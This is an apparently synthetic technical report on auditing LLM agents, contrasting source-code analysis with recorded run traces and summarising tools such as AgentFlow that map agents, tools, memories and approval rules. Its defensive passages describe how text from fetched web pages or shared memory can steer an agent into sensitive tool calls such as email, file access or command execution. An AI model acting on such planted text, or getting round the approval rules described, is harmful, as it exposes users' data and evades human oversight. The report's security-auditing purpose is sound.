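# Observing LLM agents through their source code and through records of their runs

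## Reading an agent's code and recording its runs

An LLM agent is software in which a large language model (LLM) picks the next action and an ordinary program carries it out. Companies use such agents to search the web, change code, query databases and write to customers. Anyone who has to debug, secure or audit an agent can observe it in two ways. Static observation means reading the source code to find out which agents, tools, prompts, memories and approval rules exist and how they connect. Dynamic observation means recording the prompts, the tool calls, their results and the final output while the agent works.

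### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and puts out text. It "never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, so it cannot open a web page or send a message by itself. To turn it into an agent, a developer adds tools, which are functions or services that the surrounding program can call for the model. The program sends the model a description of each tool along with the user's request. If the model's output contains a structured request with a tool's name and arguments, the program makes the call.

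The rest is repetition. OpenAI's *Running agents*, part of the manual for the company's Agents SDK (a library for building agents), describes a loop that comes down to four steps:

1. The program calls the model with the current agent's instructions and the conversation so far.
2. If the output contains tool calls, the program executes them, appends the results to the conversation and goes back to step 1.
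3. If the output contains a handoff, which is a transfer of control from one agent to another, the program switches to the other agent and goes back to step 1.
4. If the output is a final answer without tool calls, the loop ends.

A developer can also cap the number of turns, and the SDK raises an error when a run exceeds the cap. Every tool result goes into the next prompt, so a sentence on a web page that the agent fetched in the first turn can change which tool the model requests in the second.

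### A program with two agents

An agent program is source code that builds one or more agents, usually through a framework such as LangGraph, CrewAI or the OpenAI Agents SDK. In the OpenAI SDK, an agent is little more than a configuration. The software developer Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Agents SDK*, describes it as a class that gives an LLM a system prompt and access to specific tools. The program below adapts the example that *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses to introduce a code analyser of the same name. It omits the import lines and the definitions of `search_engine` and `MAIL_SERVER`, and the choice of model does not matter.

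```python
session = SQLiteSession("research-memory", "memory.db")

@function_tool
def web_search(query: str) -> str:
    return search_engine.top_results(query)

send_email = HostedMCPTool(tool_config={
    "type": "mcp", "server_label": "mail", "server_url": MAIL_SERVER,
    "require_approval": "always"})

ops_agent = Agent(name="OpsAgent", model="gpt-4o",
    instructions="Send the notices you are asked for.", tools=[send_email])

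research_agent = Agent(name="ResearchAgent", model="gpt-4o",
    instructions="Look things up. Hand over to OpsAgent to notify people.",
    tools=[web_search], handoffs=[handoff(ops_agent)])

result = await Runner.run(research_agent,
    "Find this week's updates and notify alice@example.com", session=session)
```

ResearchAgent can search the web and hand over to OpsAgent, which can send email but needs approval for each one. The two agents share a session, a stored conversation that the SDK loads before each run and extends afterwards. Text that ResearchAgent brought in during one run can therefore reach OpsAgent in a later one.

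The email tool is on an MCP server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for offering tools to agents, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools through it and lists them on request. In the example, the list has one entry, `send_email`. The list is not in the code, which contains the server's address and a variable that the programmer happened to name `send_email`. OpenAI's interface fetches the list from the server at run time. The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed the opening handshake and stopped the list from varying between connections, but the server's operator can still change the list without changing the agent program.

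Suppose that someone runs the program. The SDK sends the model ResearchAgent's instructions, the request and the descriptions of two tools, `web_search` and the handoff. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the SDK presents a handoff to the model as a tool whose name starts with `transfer_to_`. The model outputs a call to `web_search`. The program runs the function, appends the results and calls the model again, and this time the model outputs the transfer call. OpsAgent takes over and receives the whole earlier conversation, and the model outputs a call to `send_email` with Alice's address and a summary of the updates. Because the approval rule is "always", the run pauses until a person decides. OpenAI treats what follows as part of the same run, resumed from its saved state. The person approves, OpenAI's interface passes the call to the mail server, the server's reply is added to the conversation,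 and one last model call produces a final answer saying that Alice has been notified.

A trajectory is the ordered record of these steps. It holds the prompts, model outputs, tool calls, tool results and final output of one run. Recording it requires instrumentation, the code or system mechanism that writes the record while the agent runs. According to OpenAI's *Integrations and observability*, the Agents SDK has some instrumentation built in and by default keeps a trace (the stored record of a run) containing each model call, the tool calls and their outputs, and the handoffs.

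Both kinds of observation can produce an agent topology, which is the graph of agents, tools, prompts, models, memories and control rules, with the connections between them. Analysts get the recovered topology from source code and the observed topology from recorded runs. The two are nearly the same for the Tuesday run. If ResearchAgent had answered immediately without calling a tool, the observed topology would have included one agent with its prompt, model and memory, but no tools.

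### What the code permits and what a run did

A reader can learn several facts from the code without running it, provided that `web_search` only searches. ResearchAgent has no mail tool, so an email can go out only after a handoff. OpsAgent has no handoffs, so once it has control, it keeps it until the run ends. No email goes out without approval. These facts hold for every run of the program.

Wang and colleagues point out that a code analyser cannot determine which of the permitted runs will take place, such as whether ResearchAgent will search, whether it will hand over, or whether OpsAgent will then send anything. At each model call, ResearchAgent's model can search, hand over or answer, and OpsAgent's model can email or answer. The human reviewer can approve or reject each email. If a run has at most ten model calls, with one request per call, there are 1,023 different sequences that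 end in an answer, before counting the different queries, recipients and message texts.

In ordinary code, a reader can at least see the conditions that select a path. The example contains no `if` statement. Its branching happens inside the model, whose output can differ between two runs that start from the same request.

Analysts deal with this through over-approximation, which means accepting a result that includes everything the program might do and therefore some things it never does. AgentFlow assumes that the model could output any request the program allows, so it treats every tool in an agent's list as a possible call and every declared handoff as a possible transfer (the next section explains how an analyser finds them in the source). This produces false alarms. If ResearchAgent's instructions forbade handoffs at weekends, the analyser would still have to include a possible weekend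 handoff to OpsAgent, because an instruction in a prompt only makes an output less likely. The analyser can rely on the approval rule, however, because software outside the model enforces it.

A little notation makes the relation between the two methods exact. Let *P* be the set of things the program can really do, *S* the set that a code analysis reports as possible, and *D* the set that appears in the recorded runs. If the analysis covers everything and the recorder makes no mistakes, then

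*D* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *S*.

The agent cannot take an action outside *S*, but it can take any action in *D* because it has already done so. Neither method can establish whether an action in *S* but outside *D* is impossible in practice or would occur with the right prompt.

Existing analysers fall short of the second inclusion. Wang and colleagues manually reviewed the source code of 100 agents that had privileged tools but that AgentFlow had not reported as risky, and found nine real risks. AgentFlow missed these partly because some programs attach tools only while running or use home-made wrappers around system commands. So when an analyser finds no path, that is evidence but not proof that none exists, and the strength of the evidence depends on how the programmer wrote the code.

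Recorded runs have the opposite limit, since no number of them can show that an agent never does something. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of deleting a file on each run has about a 74% chance of getting through 300 runs without deleting anything, so an observer with 300 clean trajectories cannot tell it from a harmless one. More runs reduce the doubt, but only for the kinds of request that somebody thought to try.

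### The distinction in ordinary program analysis

Software engineers distinguished between analyzing code and observing its runs long before LLM agents existed. The Dagstuhl research seminar *Understanding Program Dynamics* (2003), held in Germany, gave the classical definitions: static analysis deduces from the code what can and cannot happen in all possible runs, and dynamic analysis observes facts in a concrete run. Earlier that year, Ernst's *Static and dynamic analysis* (2003) had described the trade-offs of each approach.

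Static analysis of the kind compilers use to optimise code is typically sound, meaning that its results hold for every input and environment, but this soundness makes the results vague. Ernst gives the example of a function that returns the absolute value of its argument. A cautious analyser might report that the function returns a non-negative number, or merely that it returns a number. Both statements are true of every run, but the programmer wanted to know more. The statement "OpsAgent may call the mail server" is vague in the same way.

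Dynamic analysis, which includes testing and profiling, gives exact results for the runs it observes, but other runs may differ. Ernst warns that analysis with a badly chosen set of tests yields properties of the test set, which can be hard to tell from properties of the program. For example, if every test request to the two-agent program happens to name a person to notify, most of the recorded runs will contain a handoff, and an observer may mistake a result of the testers' choices for a rule of the program. A dynamic analysis could in principle also be sound if it observed every possible execution, but nontrivial programs usually have infinitely many, which is why Ernst says that dynamic analysis demonstrates "the presence (not the absence) of errors".

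Some questions are hard to answer with one method and trivial with the other. Ernst gives the example of whether two pointers in a program refer to the same place in memory. Even static algorithms that take exponential time do not always determine this precisely, but a running program can compare the pointers in one machine cycle. Similarly, reading the agent program will not reveal the mail server's list of tools, but a single request to the server returns it.

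Ernst also thought the gap was narrower than the two research communities believed. He compared two tools for finding memory errors in C programs. Purify inserts instructions that track the state of every byte while the program runs, and LCLint applies essentially the same rules to the source code, with the help of annotations from the programmer. According to Ernst, both kinds of analysis directly examine only a subset of executions and generalise from it. A dynamic analysis uses the executions that somebody ran, while a static analysis uses those that fit a simplifying assumption, for instance that the program runs each loop at most once.

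Testers have long measured their progress by the share of the code that their tests execute. But Moshkovich and Zeltyn (2025) argue in *Taming Uncertainty via Automation* that executing all of an agent's code paths does not guarantee that the tests have covered all relevant behaviours. The program shown above is an extreme case. A run that makes one web search and then answers immediately executes every line, but the tester learns nothing about how the agent uses email.

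### Which method answers which question

| Question about the example | Where to look | What an observer finds there |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools can ResearchAgent reach? | The code, plus a request to the mail server for its list | `web_search` directly, and the server's tools through a handoff |
| Did it send the email on Tuesday? | The trajectory of Tuesday's run | The call, its arguments, the approval and the server's reply |
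| Why did a run fail? | The trajectory, then the code | The step that went wrong, and whether the program allowed another route |
| Could it ever delete a file? | The code for a "no", a single recorded deletion for a "yes" | No local tool for deleting files, and an open question about the server |

A trajectory contains the mail server's reply to the call, but checking whether the email reached Alice's inbox requires the mail system's own logs.

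The last question is the hardest of the four. A reader of the code can check the body of `web_search` and rule out deletion there, but usually can't see the mail server's code. The server's operator could add a tool for deleting attachments at any time, and it would appear in the list given to OpsAgent's model with no change to the program. The program's code does determine the condition for using such a tool. OpenAI lets a developer set one approval policy for a whole server or a separate one for each named tool. The example sets a single "always", so a person would have to approve calls to the new tool too.

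## Recovering the agents, tools and connections from source code

Anyone who knows the OpenAI SDK can read the two-agent program above and draw its topology in a few minutes. In larger programs, the agents, tools and prompts are spread over dozens of files, so tracing them by hand is slow and error-prone. Wang and colleagues built AgentFlow to automate this. It finds where the code uses a framework, works out which object each name there refers to, and records the results as facts in a uniform format. It then joins these facts into a graph, first within each agent and then between agents.

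### Finding the framework's constructs

A general-purpose code analyser misses most of an agent program's structure. It treats `Agent(name="OpsAgent", tools=[send_email])` as a call that creates an object. No line of the program calls `send_email`, because the function runs only when the model requests it. An ordinary call graph, which records which functions call which, therefore does not connect OpsAgent to the mail server.

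AgentFlow gets the missing knowledge from a registry, a hand-written list of framework constructs and their meanings. With the registry for the OpenAI SDK, the analyser finds seven constructs in the example: `SQLiteSession(...)`, `@function_tool` (which turns the function `web_search` into a tool), `HostedMCPTool(...)`, the two `Agent(...)` calls, `handoff(...)` and `Runner.run(...)`.

The registry has 143 constructs from five frameworks: 48 for the OpenAI Agents SDK, 31 for Semantic Kernel, 27 for LangChain and LangGraph, 22 for LlamaIndex and 15 for CrewAI. Only three of the LangChain and LangGraph constructs concern data flow, compared with 12 for the OpenAI Agents SDK. LangGraph programs pass most of their data through one shared state object, so the lower count doesn't necessarily mean worse coverage.

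Somebody has to keep the registry up to date, because frameworks change quickly and AgentFlow overlooks any construct missing from it. AgentFlow also reads only Python, and Wang and colleagues describe it as less effective on agent structures built without a framework's standard functions.

### Resolving names

Constructs refer to other objects by name, and alias resolution traces each name back to its object. This is easy in the example. The name `send_email` in OpsAgent's tool list leads to the `HostedMCPTool` a few lines higher, `ops_agent` in the handoff leads to OpsAgent, and `session` in the last line leads to the `SQLiteSession`. In a bigger program, the connection between OpsAgent and the mail server might look like this:

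```python
# mail_tools.py
send_email = HostedMCPTool(tool_config={...})

# agents.py
from mail_tools import send_email as notifier
office_tools = [notifier]
ops_agent = Agent(name="OpsAgent", tools=office_tools)
```

The analyser has to follow `office_tools` to the list, the list to `notifier`, and `notifier` to another file, which contains the server and its approval rule. If it fails at any of these steps, it still reports an agent and an MCP server but no connection between them, and someone reading the graph will conclude that OpsAgent cannot send email.

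AgentFlow leaves this work to YASA, an existing code analyser that supplies the function behind each call, the values of the arguments and their positions in the source. A name can refer to several objects, for example when an `if` statement picks one of two tool lists. An over-approximating analyser then has to keep both. If the program reads its tool list from a database, the source code doesn't show which tools are on it, and finding them requires the methods described in a later section.

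### Writing the facts

AgentFlow records its findings as short statements, each with an operation and the objects it applies to, such as `Transfer(ResearchAgent, OpsAgent)`. An OpenAI handoff and a LangGraph edge between two agents both become a `Transfer`, so later steps work the same way for all five frameworks.

Wang and colleagues print an excerpt of the facts for their version of the example. Written out in full for the program in this report's first section, in nearly the same notation, there are 29:

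| Kind of fact | Facts in the example |
|---|---|
| Definitions (8) | `AgentDef` and `PromptDef` for each agent; `ToolDef(web_search)`; `MCPDef(send_email)`; `StateDef(session)`; `PolicyDef(approval)` |
| Bindings (8) | `BindModel`, `BindPrompt` and `BindState` for each agent; `BindTool(ResearchAgent, web_search)`; `BindMCP(OpsAgent, send_email)` |
| Control flow (4) | `Call(ResearchAgent, web_search)`; `Transfer(ResearchAgent, OpsAgent)`; `Call(OpsAgent, send_email)`; `BranchIf(approval, send_email)` |
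| Data flow (9) | `ReadState` and `WriteState` for each agent; `ToolCallArg` and `ToolCallRet` for each agent and its tool; `InterAgentMsg(ResearchAgent, OpsAgent)` |

The session is the hardest item to get right because the program passes it to `Runner.run`, not to either agent. After a handoff, OpsAgent continues the same run, so its messages are stored in the same conversation. The printed excerpt binds the session only to ResearchAgent. The table also binds it to OpsAgent, because otherwise the graph would omit the memory that the two agents share.

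### The Agent Dependency Graph

AgentFlow's form of the recovered topology is the Agent Dependency Graph. It has one set of nodes and three sets of edges. Each node belongs to exactly one of six types:

- *A*: agents
- *I*: prompts, including an agent's instructions
- *M*: models
- *C*: capabilities, meaning tools, MCP servers and packaged skills
- *H*: memories, such as a session
- *G*: control policies, such as approval rules and guardrails

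(A comparison table in the same paper credits AgentFlow with seven node types, but the formal definition has six.)

Component edges have no direction and connect elements that the programmer has put together. They link an agent to its prompt, model, capabilities and memory; a policy to the agent or capability it governs; and two agents in the same workflow to each other.

Control-flow edges have a direction and come from a set of transitions *T*, where

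*T* ⊆ *A* × (*G* ∪ {⊥}) × (*A* ∪ *C*).

Each transition is a triple of an agent, a policy and a target, which is either another agent or a capability. The symbol ⊥ means there is no policy. For example, (ResearchAgent, ⊥, OpsAgent) means ResearchAgent can hand over to OpsAgent freely, and (OpsAgent, approval, `send_email`) means OpsAgent's call to `send_email` must pass the approval rule. An unguarded transition (*a*, ⊥, *t*) becomes the edge *a* → *t*. A guarded transition (*a*, *g*, *t*) becomes two edges, *a* → *g* and *g* → *t*.

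Turning triples into edges can lose information. Suppose the program also had an AdminAgent with a `delete_file` tool, and the graph used one approval node for both agents. The transitions (OpsAgent, approval, `send_email`) and (AdminAgent, approval, `delete_file`) would then produce four edges, which contain the path OpsAgent → approval → `delete_file` even though no transition lets OpsAgent delete anything. The triples still show which agent can reach which tool, as would a graph that gave every guarded call its own policy node.

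Six kinds of data-flow edges show where information can travel. A prompt can influence an agent. An agent can send arguments to a capability and get results back. It can also pass a message to another agent, including the contents of a handoff, and write to a memory or read from it.

### Building the graph

AgentFlow first builds the part of the graph inside each agent. It turns definitions into nodes and bindings into component edges. It turns `Call(ResearchAgent, web_search)` into a control-flow edge, and combines `Call(OpsAgent, send_email)` and `BranchIf(approval, send_email)` into a guarded transition. It then adds data-flow edges from each prompt to its agent, and in both directions between each agent and its tool. At this stage, the graph has no control-flow or data-flow path between the two agents.

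The analyser then connects the agents. It turns the `Transfer` fact into a control-flow edge from ResearchAgent to OpsAgent, and the `InterAgentMsg` fact into a data-flow edge alongside it. Shared memory needs a separate rule because no construct in the code declares a flow through it. If one agent writes to a memory and another reads from it, AgentFlow adds the path agent → memory → agent.

The recovered topology of the example has nine nodes: two agents, two prompts, one model, the search tool, the mail server, the session and the approval rule. It has 25 edges:

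| Edge set | Edges |
|---|---|
| Component (10) | Each agent with its prompt, its model and the session; ResearchAgent with `web_search`; OpsAgent with `send_email`; the approval rule with `send_email`; ResearchAgent with OpsAgent |
| Control flow (4) | ResearchAgent → `web_search`; ResearchAgent → OpsAgent; OpsAgent → approval; approval → `send_email` |
| Data flow (11) | Each prompt → its agent; ResearchAgent ⇄ `web_search`; OpsAgent ⇄ `send_email`; ResearchAgent → OpsAgent; each agent ⇄ the session |

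The node `send_email` stands for the whole mail server, whatever tools it offers.

The graph also shows a data path that is easy to overlook in the code: `send_email` → OpsAgent → session → ResearchAgent → `web_search`. Control never returns from OpsAgent to ResearchAgent, but text in the mail server's reply could reach ResearchAgent through the session and influence a search query in a later run. The graph doesn't show timing, so readers have to infer that this takes a second run.

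### Matching patterns in the syntax tree

Two earlier open-source tools, SplxAI's *Agentic Radar* and Repello AI's *Agent Wiz*, use a simpler method. They parse the source into a syntax tree, in which each call is a node with its function and arguments as branches. They then search the tree for known patterns, such as a call to `Agent` with a list under `tools`, and record the matches. Wang and colleagues classify both tools as relying primarily on this kind of parsing.

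Recovering the graph of agents, tools and connections from source code takes little effort because the analyst does not have to install or run the agent program. A tool developer can support another framework by writing another parser. Agent Wiz has ten parsers, including ones for the OpenAI SDK, LangGraph, CrewAI and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), and writes the graph to a JSON file. Agentic Radar covers LangGraph, CrewAI, the OpenAI SDK, AutoGen and n8n, a workflow builder. It produces a web page with the graph, the tools, the MCP servers and known vulnerabilities, and its basic scan does not send code to anyone.

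A purely pattern-based matcher works well on the original example, where each tool list is inside the `Agent` call. In the two-file version, it would find the name `office_tools` instead of a list. A developer can add a rule for that case and another for imports, but each rule reimplements part of alias resolution.

Agentic Radar no longer appears to be maintained. SplxAI released it in March 2025 with the post *Introducing Agentic Radar* (2025), and that November SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the security company Zscaler was acquiring SplxAI. Beam's *Is splx-ai/agentic-radar still actively maintained?* (2026), a page on a site that tracks open-source projects, lists the last commit as 27 November 2025, and in May 2026 it rated the project as not actively maintained. Meshkore's *agentic-radar* (2026), a page in a second directory, still listed the same date in mid-June. Agent Wiz has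 been inactive since 2 November 2025, according to Meshkore's *Agent-Wiz* (2026). People can still install both tools, but neither is likely to recognise constructs that the frameworks have added since.

### Asking the framework for its own graph

If an analyst can load the program, some frameworks can also export the structure they hold when they are ready to run an agent. By then, Python has resolved every name, so `office_tools` is a list with a tool in it.

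LangGraph is the most natural case because its programs are already graphs. According to LangChain, the company that develops it, nodes are functions that do the work, edges determine which function runs next, and the programmer must compile the graph before running it. The compiled graph has a `get_graph()` method that exports the nodes and edges, and LangChain shows how to draw the result. In a tutorial from krishnaik.in, the programmer declares two edges but the export has three, because LangGraph adds the edge to the end of the graph itself. A source code analyser needs a rule to recover that edge.

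The export is less dependable when a node picks its own successor. In LangGraph, ResearchAgent's part of the example could look like this:

```python
def research(state) -> Command[Literal["ops", "__end__"]]:
    reply = call_model(state)
    next_step = "ops" if wants_email(reply) else "__end__"
    return Command(update={"messages": [reply]}, goto=next_step)
```

The value of `goto` picks the next node at run time. LangChain's documentation tells programmers to list the allowed destinations in the return type, here `Command[Literal["ops", "__end__"]]`, because that "tells LangGraph which edges to render". If the programmer forgets a destination, the diagram can lack an edge that the program follows. In the forum thread *Displaying conditional edges in Mermaid diagram*, a user reports seeing such incomplete diagrams. The reply says that LangGraph finds these edges when it compiles the graph,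 but does not mention the annotation. A missing edge is worse than an extra one for anyone who wants to rule something out, because the exported set *S*, in the notation of the first section, no longer contains all of *P*, the things that the program can do.

A LangGraph graph can also omit many details, because each node is an ordinary function that can call a model or run any other code. An `ops` node that sends email internally appears as a single box, without the mail server or any approval rule.

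The OpenAI SDK's `draw_graph` function takes an agent and draws the agents, tools and handoffs connected to it, with one box for each MCP server, according to its documentation, *Agent visualization*. Given ResearchAgent, it should draw both agents, the search tool, the handoff and a box for the mail server. It cannot draw the session, because the program passes the session to `Runner.run` and not to an agent. The documentation also lists no symbols for prompts, models or approval rules, so the picture would not show that a person has to approve each email.

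Loading a program also executes at least part of it. The analyst has to install its libraries and may have to supply passwords and keys. The two-agent example ends with a line that starts a run, so loading the whole file to draw a picture also makes ResearchAgent search the web. Loading a stranger's code outside a sandbox defeats the purpose of inspecting it before running it.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents an analyser built on this method. It converts loaded workflow objects from LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK into one kind of graph. Only LangGraph supplies explicit edges. The analyser derives CrewAI's edges from the order of the tasks and their dependencies, AutoGen's from the rules about which agent speaks next, and Google ADK's from how the programmer nested the agents. Converting each of three sample workflows took less than 0.2 milliseconds, not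 counting the time to load the program.

Agentproof often has to guess what a node does. In LangGraph it recognises a human review step by the word "human" in the node's name, so it would classify a review step called `approve_email` as a model call. Xavier and colleagues plan to look for LangGraph's interrupt markers, which pause a run before or after a node and are a more reliable sign. They also note that some frameworks let a program change its graph during a run, for example by adding an agent to a team. A graph exported before the run is then out of date.

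### Letting a language model read the code

A language model can also read the source code. In *STRIDE GPT*, a tool for finding security threats, an LLM agent explores the files in a codebase and combines its findings across subsystems. It outputs a list of threats, but the same approach could produce a list of agents and connections. Cisco's AI BOM tool, which Wang and colleagues tested, combines syntax-tree parsers with a language model.

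A language model might be able to analyze code that no registry covers. If developers write their own `make_assistant()` function, AgentFlow has no entry for it, but a language model might infer from the function's body that it creates an agent with tools. However, each analysis costs money, and unless the model runs locally, the source code goes to an outside company. The model can also produce a different graph when it analyzes the same code again. Analysts can reduce the risk of invented connections by requiring a file and line number for each one and checking them, but they can't check this way for connections that the model left out.

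There is little evidence on how well language models recover topologies from source code. In a test on 100 projects, Cisco's tool listed 17 agents and AgentFlow listed 784. But Cisco's tool mainly inventories models, so the result is weak evidence of how well a language model could find agents if asked to.

| Method | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax-tree patterns | One parser per framework | Names that lead to other files or variables; new constructs |
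| Alias resolution with a registry | Upkeep of the registry; seconds to minutes per project | Objects that exist only at run time; home-made wrappers |
| Framework export | Installing and loading the program, with any side effects | Routes that the programmer did not declare; parts that the framework leaves out |
| Language model | Model calls, and usually sending the code to a provider | Omissions and inventions, which can differ between runs |

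Someone who already runs the program in a test environment can check these methods against each other by exporting the program's graph, which takes little extra work, and comparing it with AgentFlow's. An edge that appears only in the export suggests a gap in the registry or in alias resolution, and an edge that appears only in AgentFlow's graph may indicate a missing annotation. Agentproof includes a second extractor that reads the syntax tree, but Xavier and colleagues have not yet compared its results with those of the first.

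### The comparison on 60 projects

Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow, Agent Wiz and Agentic Radar on the same 60 GitHub projects. They picked 20 at random for each of the three frameworks that all the tools support (the OpenAI SDK, LangChain/LangGraph and CrewAI) and made sure the sample included both small and large projects. They then sorted each tool's output into the same categories.

| | AgentFlow | Agent Wiz | Agentic Radar |
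|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses completed | 59 | 60 | 31 |
| Agents | 738 | 284 | 149 |
| Capabilities | 314 | 35 | 54 |
| Prompts | 599 | none | 32 |
| Models | 180 | 54 | 41 |
| Memories | 39 | none | none |
| Control policies | 60 | none | none |
| Component edges | 973 | 97 | 73 |
| Control-flow edges | 639 | 185 | 352 |
| Data-flow edges | 1,222 | none | none |
| Median nodes per project | 17 | 4 | 2.5 |
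| Median edges per project | 28 | 0 | 2 |

AgentFlow timed out on one large project. Agentic Radar failed on 29, and Wang and colleagues do not say why. The tool's age may have contributed, since they tested it on recent versions of the projects.

A higher count in the table is not necessarily a better result. The proper measures are recall, the share of the real agents and connections that a tool finds, and precision, the share of its findings that are real. Both require a correct list of agents and connections, which does not exist for these 60 projects. Agent Wiz may have missed 454 agents, or AgentFlow may have counted some agents twice and reported others that do not exist. An analyser designed to over-approximate tends to produce high counts anyway. Wang and colleagues write that two of them inspected AgentFlow's graphs for errors and omissions, but they report no figures from that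 inspection.

Agentic Radar and AgentFlow found similar numbers of control-flow edges per project, although their totals differ. Agentic Radar found 352 in the 31 projects it completed, or about 11.4 per project, and AgentFlow found 639 in 59, or about 10.8. AgentFlow's higher total could therefore come entirely from the projects on which Agentic Radar failed. These averages are only a rough guide because a few large projects dominate them. Agentic Radar's median is only two edges per project, counting edges of all kinds.

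The empty cells are stronger evidence than the large numbers. AgentFlow reported 39 memories and 60 control policies, and the other tools reported none. Unless all of these findings are wrong, the pattern matchers miss both categories entirely. In the two-agent example, they would presumably miss the session and the approval rule, along with the data path back to ResearchAgent.

Some indirect evidence supports AgentFlow's precision. Wang and colleagues audited 100 of its security warnings, which the next section discusses, and found that the reported data path was real in 98. The audit covers only the parts of the graph that lead to a warning.

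Xavier and colleagues did measure precision and recall against graphs they had annotated by hand. Agentproof scored 100% on both, for nodes and for edges, but the test consisted of 27 small cases built from stubs, which are simplified stand-ins for the real framework objects. They acknowledge that the test does not measure how well the extractor works across the variety of real programs. Neither study reports recall for the topologies of real agent programs.

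AgentFlow is fast enough for routine use. On the full collection of 5,399 GitHub projects, the median analysis took about 14 seconds, and 95% took less than 164 seconds. Wang and colleagues used a server with 128 processor cores and about a terabyte of memory, so a laptop may need longer.

In the same run, the median graph in the full collection has 208 nodes and 206 edges, compared with 17 nodes and 28 edges in the 60-project sample. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference. The mix of frameworks could be one reason, since LangChain and LangGraph account for 71% of the full collection but only a third of the sample. Project size may also differ. Neither explains why the median graph has about one edge per node in the full collection but more in the sample.

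It is more likely that the two figures count different things. In the 60-project test, Wang and colleagues first sorted the output into the common categories, which may have merged or dropped many nodes. The median project in the full collection yields 43 facts, which seems too few to produce 208 nodes of the six defined types, given that 29 facts produced nine nodes in the two-agent example. The larger graphs therefore probably contain other types of nodes too. Until Wang and colleagues clarify this, 17 is the better guide to how many agents, tools, prompts and other components a typical recovered topology contains.

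## Using the recovered topology: inventories, risky paths and endless loops

Once an analyser has put a program's agents, tools and connections into a graph, it can answer many practical questions by searching that graph. For example, the edges of OpsAgent's node show which tools it can call, and a path from a prompt to an email tool shows that text from the prompt could end up in an email.

### Which agent holds which tool

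Many companies keep a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the packages in a program, so they can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. An agent bill of materials (agent BOM) lists an agent system's agents, prompts, models, tools and memories, and records which component belongs to which agent.

A component list without these bindings can fail to show a dangerous change. If a developer of the two-agent program moved the mail server from OpsAgent to ResearchAgent, the list would stay the same, but the agent that reads strangers' web pages could request emails itself.

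AgentFlow produces its BOM with a query over the component edges. The query returns pairs (*a*, *x*), where *a* is an agent and *x* is a prompt, model, capability, memory or other agent connected to it. For the example, the useful answer has ten pairs:

| Agent | Bound to |
|---|---|
| ResearchAgent | Its prompt, the model, the session, `web_search`, OpsAgent |
| OpsAgent | Its prompt, the model, the session, `send_email`, ResearchAgent |

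This answer includes only components one edge away from the agent. Wang and colleagues' definition allows "one or more" edges, and component edges have no direction. Taken literally, it would also pair OpsAgent with `web_search` through ResearchAgent, and the BOM would no longer show which agent holds which component. The small number of bindings in their results suggests that the tool uses only direct edges.

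The query also leaves out control policies, so the BOM does not show that a person must approve each email. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) includes approvals, credentials and audit evidence, because a team needs them to decide whether to connect a particular version of an agent to a particular system. It proposes a separate document that refers to the SBOM for packages and to an AI-BOM for models. Nobody has settled the format yet. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar inventory and describes it as a concept without a ratified standard.

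Wang and colleagues compared AgentFlow with BOM tools from Drako, Trusera and Cisco on 100 projects, made up of the 60 from their earlier test and 20 each for LlamaIndex and Semantic Kernel:

| | AgentFlow | Drako | Trusera | Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses completed | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Agents | 784 | 141 | none | 17 |
| Models | 260 | 201 | 236 | 90 |
| Prompts | 434 | 275 | none | none |
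| Capabilities | 565 | 194 | none | 4 |
| Memories | 37 | none | none | 3 |
| All entries | 2,295 | 971 | 3,615 | 141 |
| Agent–capability bindings | 403 | none | none | none |
| Agent–model bindings | 254 | none | none | 20 |
| Other agent bindings | 269 | none | none | none |
| All relationships | 1,008 | 107 | none | 22 |

Trusera's tool produced the longest inventory, but it lists no agents. Most of its entries are software packages, models and similar items. Drako's tool found agents and capabilities, but none of its 107 relationships connects an agent to a component. Only AgentFlow's output shows which agent holds which tool. As in the 60-project test, the table compares only counts. Wang and colleagues inspected AgentFlow's BOMs for errors and omissions but report no figures from that inspection.

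AgentFlow's BOMs have large gaps of their own. Each agent–capability binding covers one capability, so the 403 bindings leave at least 162 of the 565 capabilities with no recorded agent. The 183 agent–prompt bindings leave at least 601 of the 784 agents with no recorded prompt. Some of these components may be unused code, but alias resolution may have failed on others, so an auditor should not assume that a tool with no recorded agent can't be called by one. The counting rules are also unclear, because AgentFlow found 599 prompts in the original 60 projects but only 434 in the full set of 100, which includes those 60.

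### From a prompt to a sensitive tool

A prompt-to-tool path is a route by which text in a prompt can influence the arguments of a sensitive tool, such as one that sends data out or runs commands. AgentFlow reports a prompt *p*, an agent *a* and a tool *c* when three conditions hold:

1. Data-flow edges lead from *p* to *a*, possibly through other agents or a memory.
2. Control-flow edges lead from *a* to *c*.
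3. A data-flow edge carries arguments directly from *a* to *c*.

If the mail server counts as sensitive and both agents' instructions count as sources, the query returns two results for the example. OpsAgent's prompt can influence the email, and so can ResearchAgent's, because the handoff carries text to OpsAgent. OpsAgent calls the server in both results. ResearchAgent meets the second condition because control can pass from it through OpsAgent to the server, but it fails the third because it never supplies the arguments. The third condition also removes the false route from OpsAgent to `delete_file` that a shared approval node would create.

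AgentFlow flagged 238 of the 5,399 projects in the full collection (4.4%) and reported 4,357 findings in them. In 129 of the flagged projects, a path leads to a tool that sends data out, in 74 to file access, in 42 to a database query and in 41 to command or code execution. Some projects have more than one kind of path.

The share of flagged projects varies widely between frameworks:

| Framework | Projects | Flagged | Share | Data-flow constructs in the registry |
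|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaIndex | 146 | 27 | 18% | 7 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 442 | 63 | 14% | 12 |
| Semantic Kernel | 41 | 5 | 12% | 6 |
| LangChain/LangGraph | 3,823 | 133 | 3% | 3 |
| CrewAI | 947 | 10 | 1% | 4 |

AgentFlow may overlook more paths in the two frameworks with the lowest shares, because its registry has the fewest data-flow constructs for them. Differences in what people build with each framework could also explain the pattern, so the shares don't show that CrewAI programs are safer.

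### How reliable the reports are

Wang and colleagues read the source code behind 100 of the reports and confirmed 73 as vulnerabilities. If those 100 were a random sample, the share of all reports that are real vulnerabilities is probably between 64% and 81%. The headline figure of 238 counts flagged projects, including those with no confirmed vulnerability.

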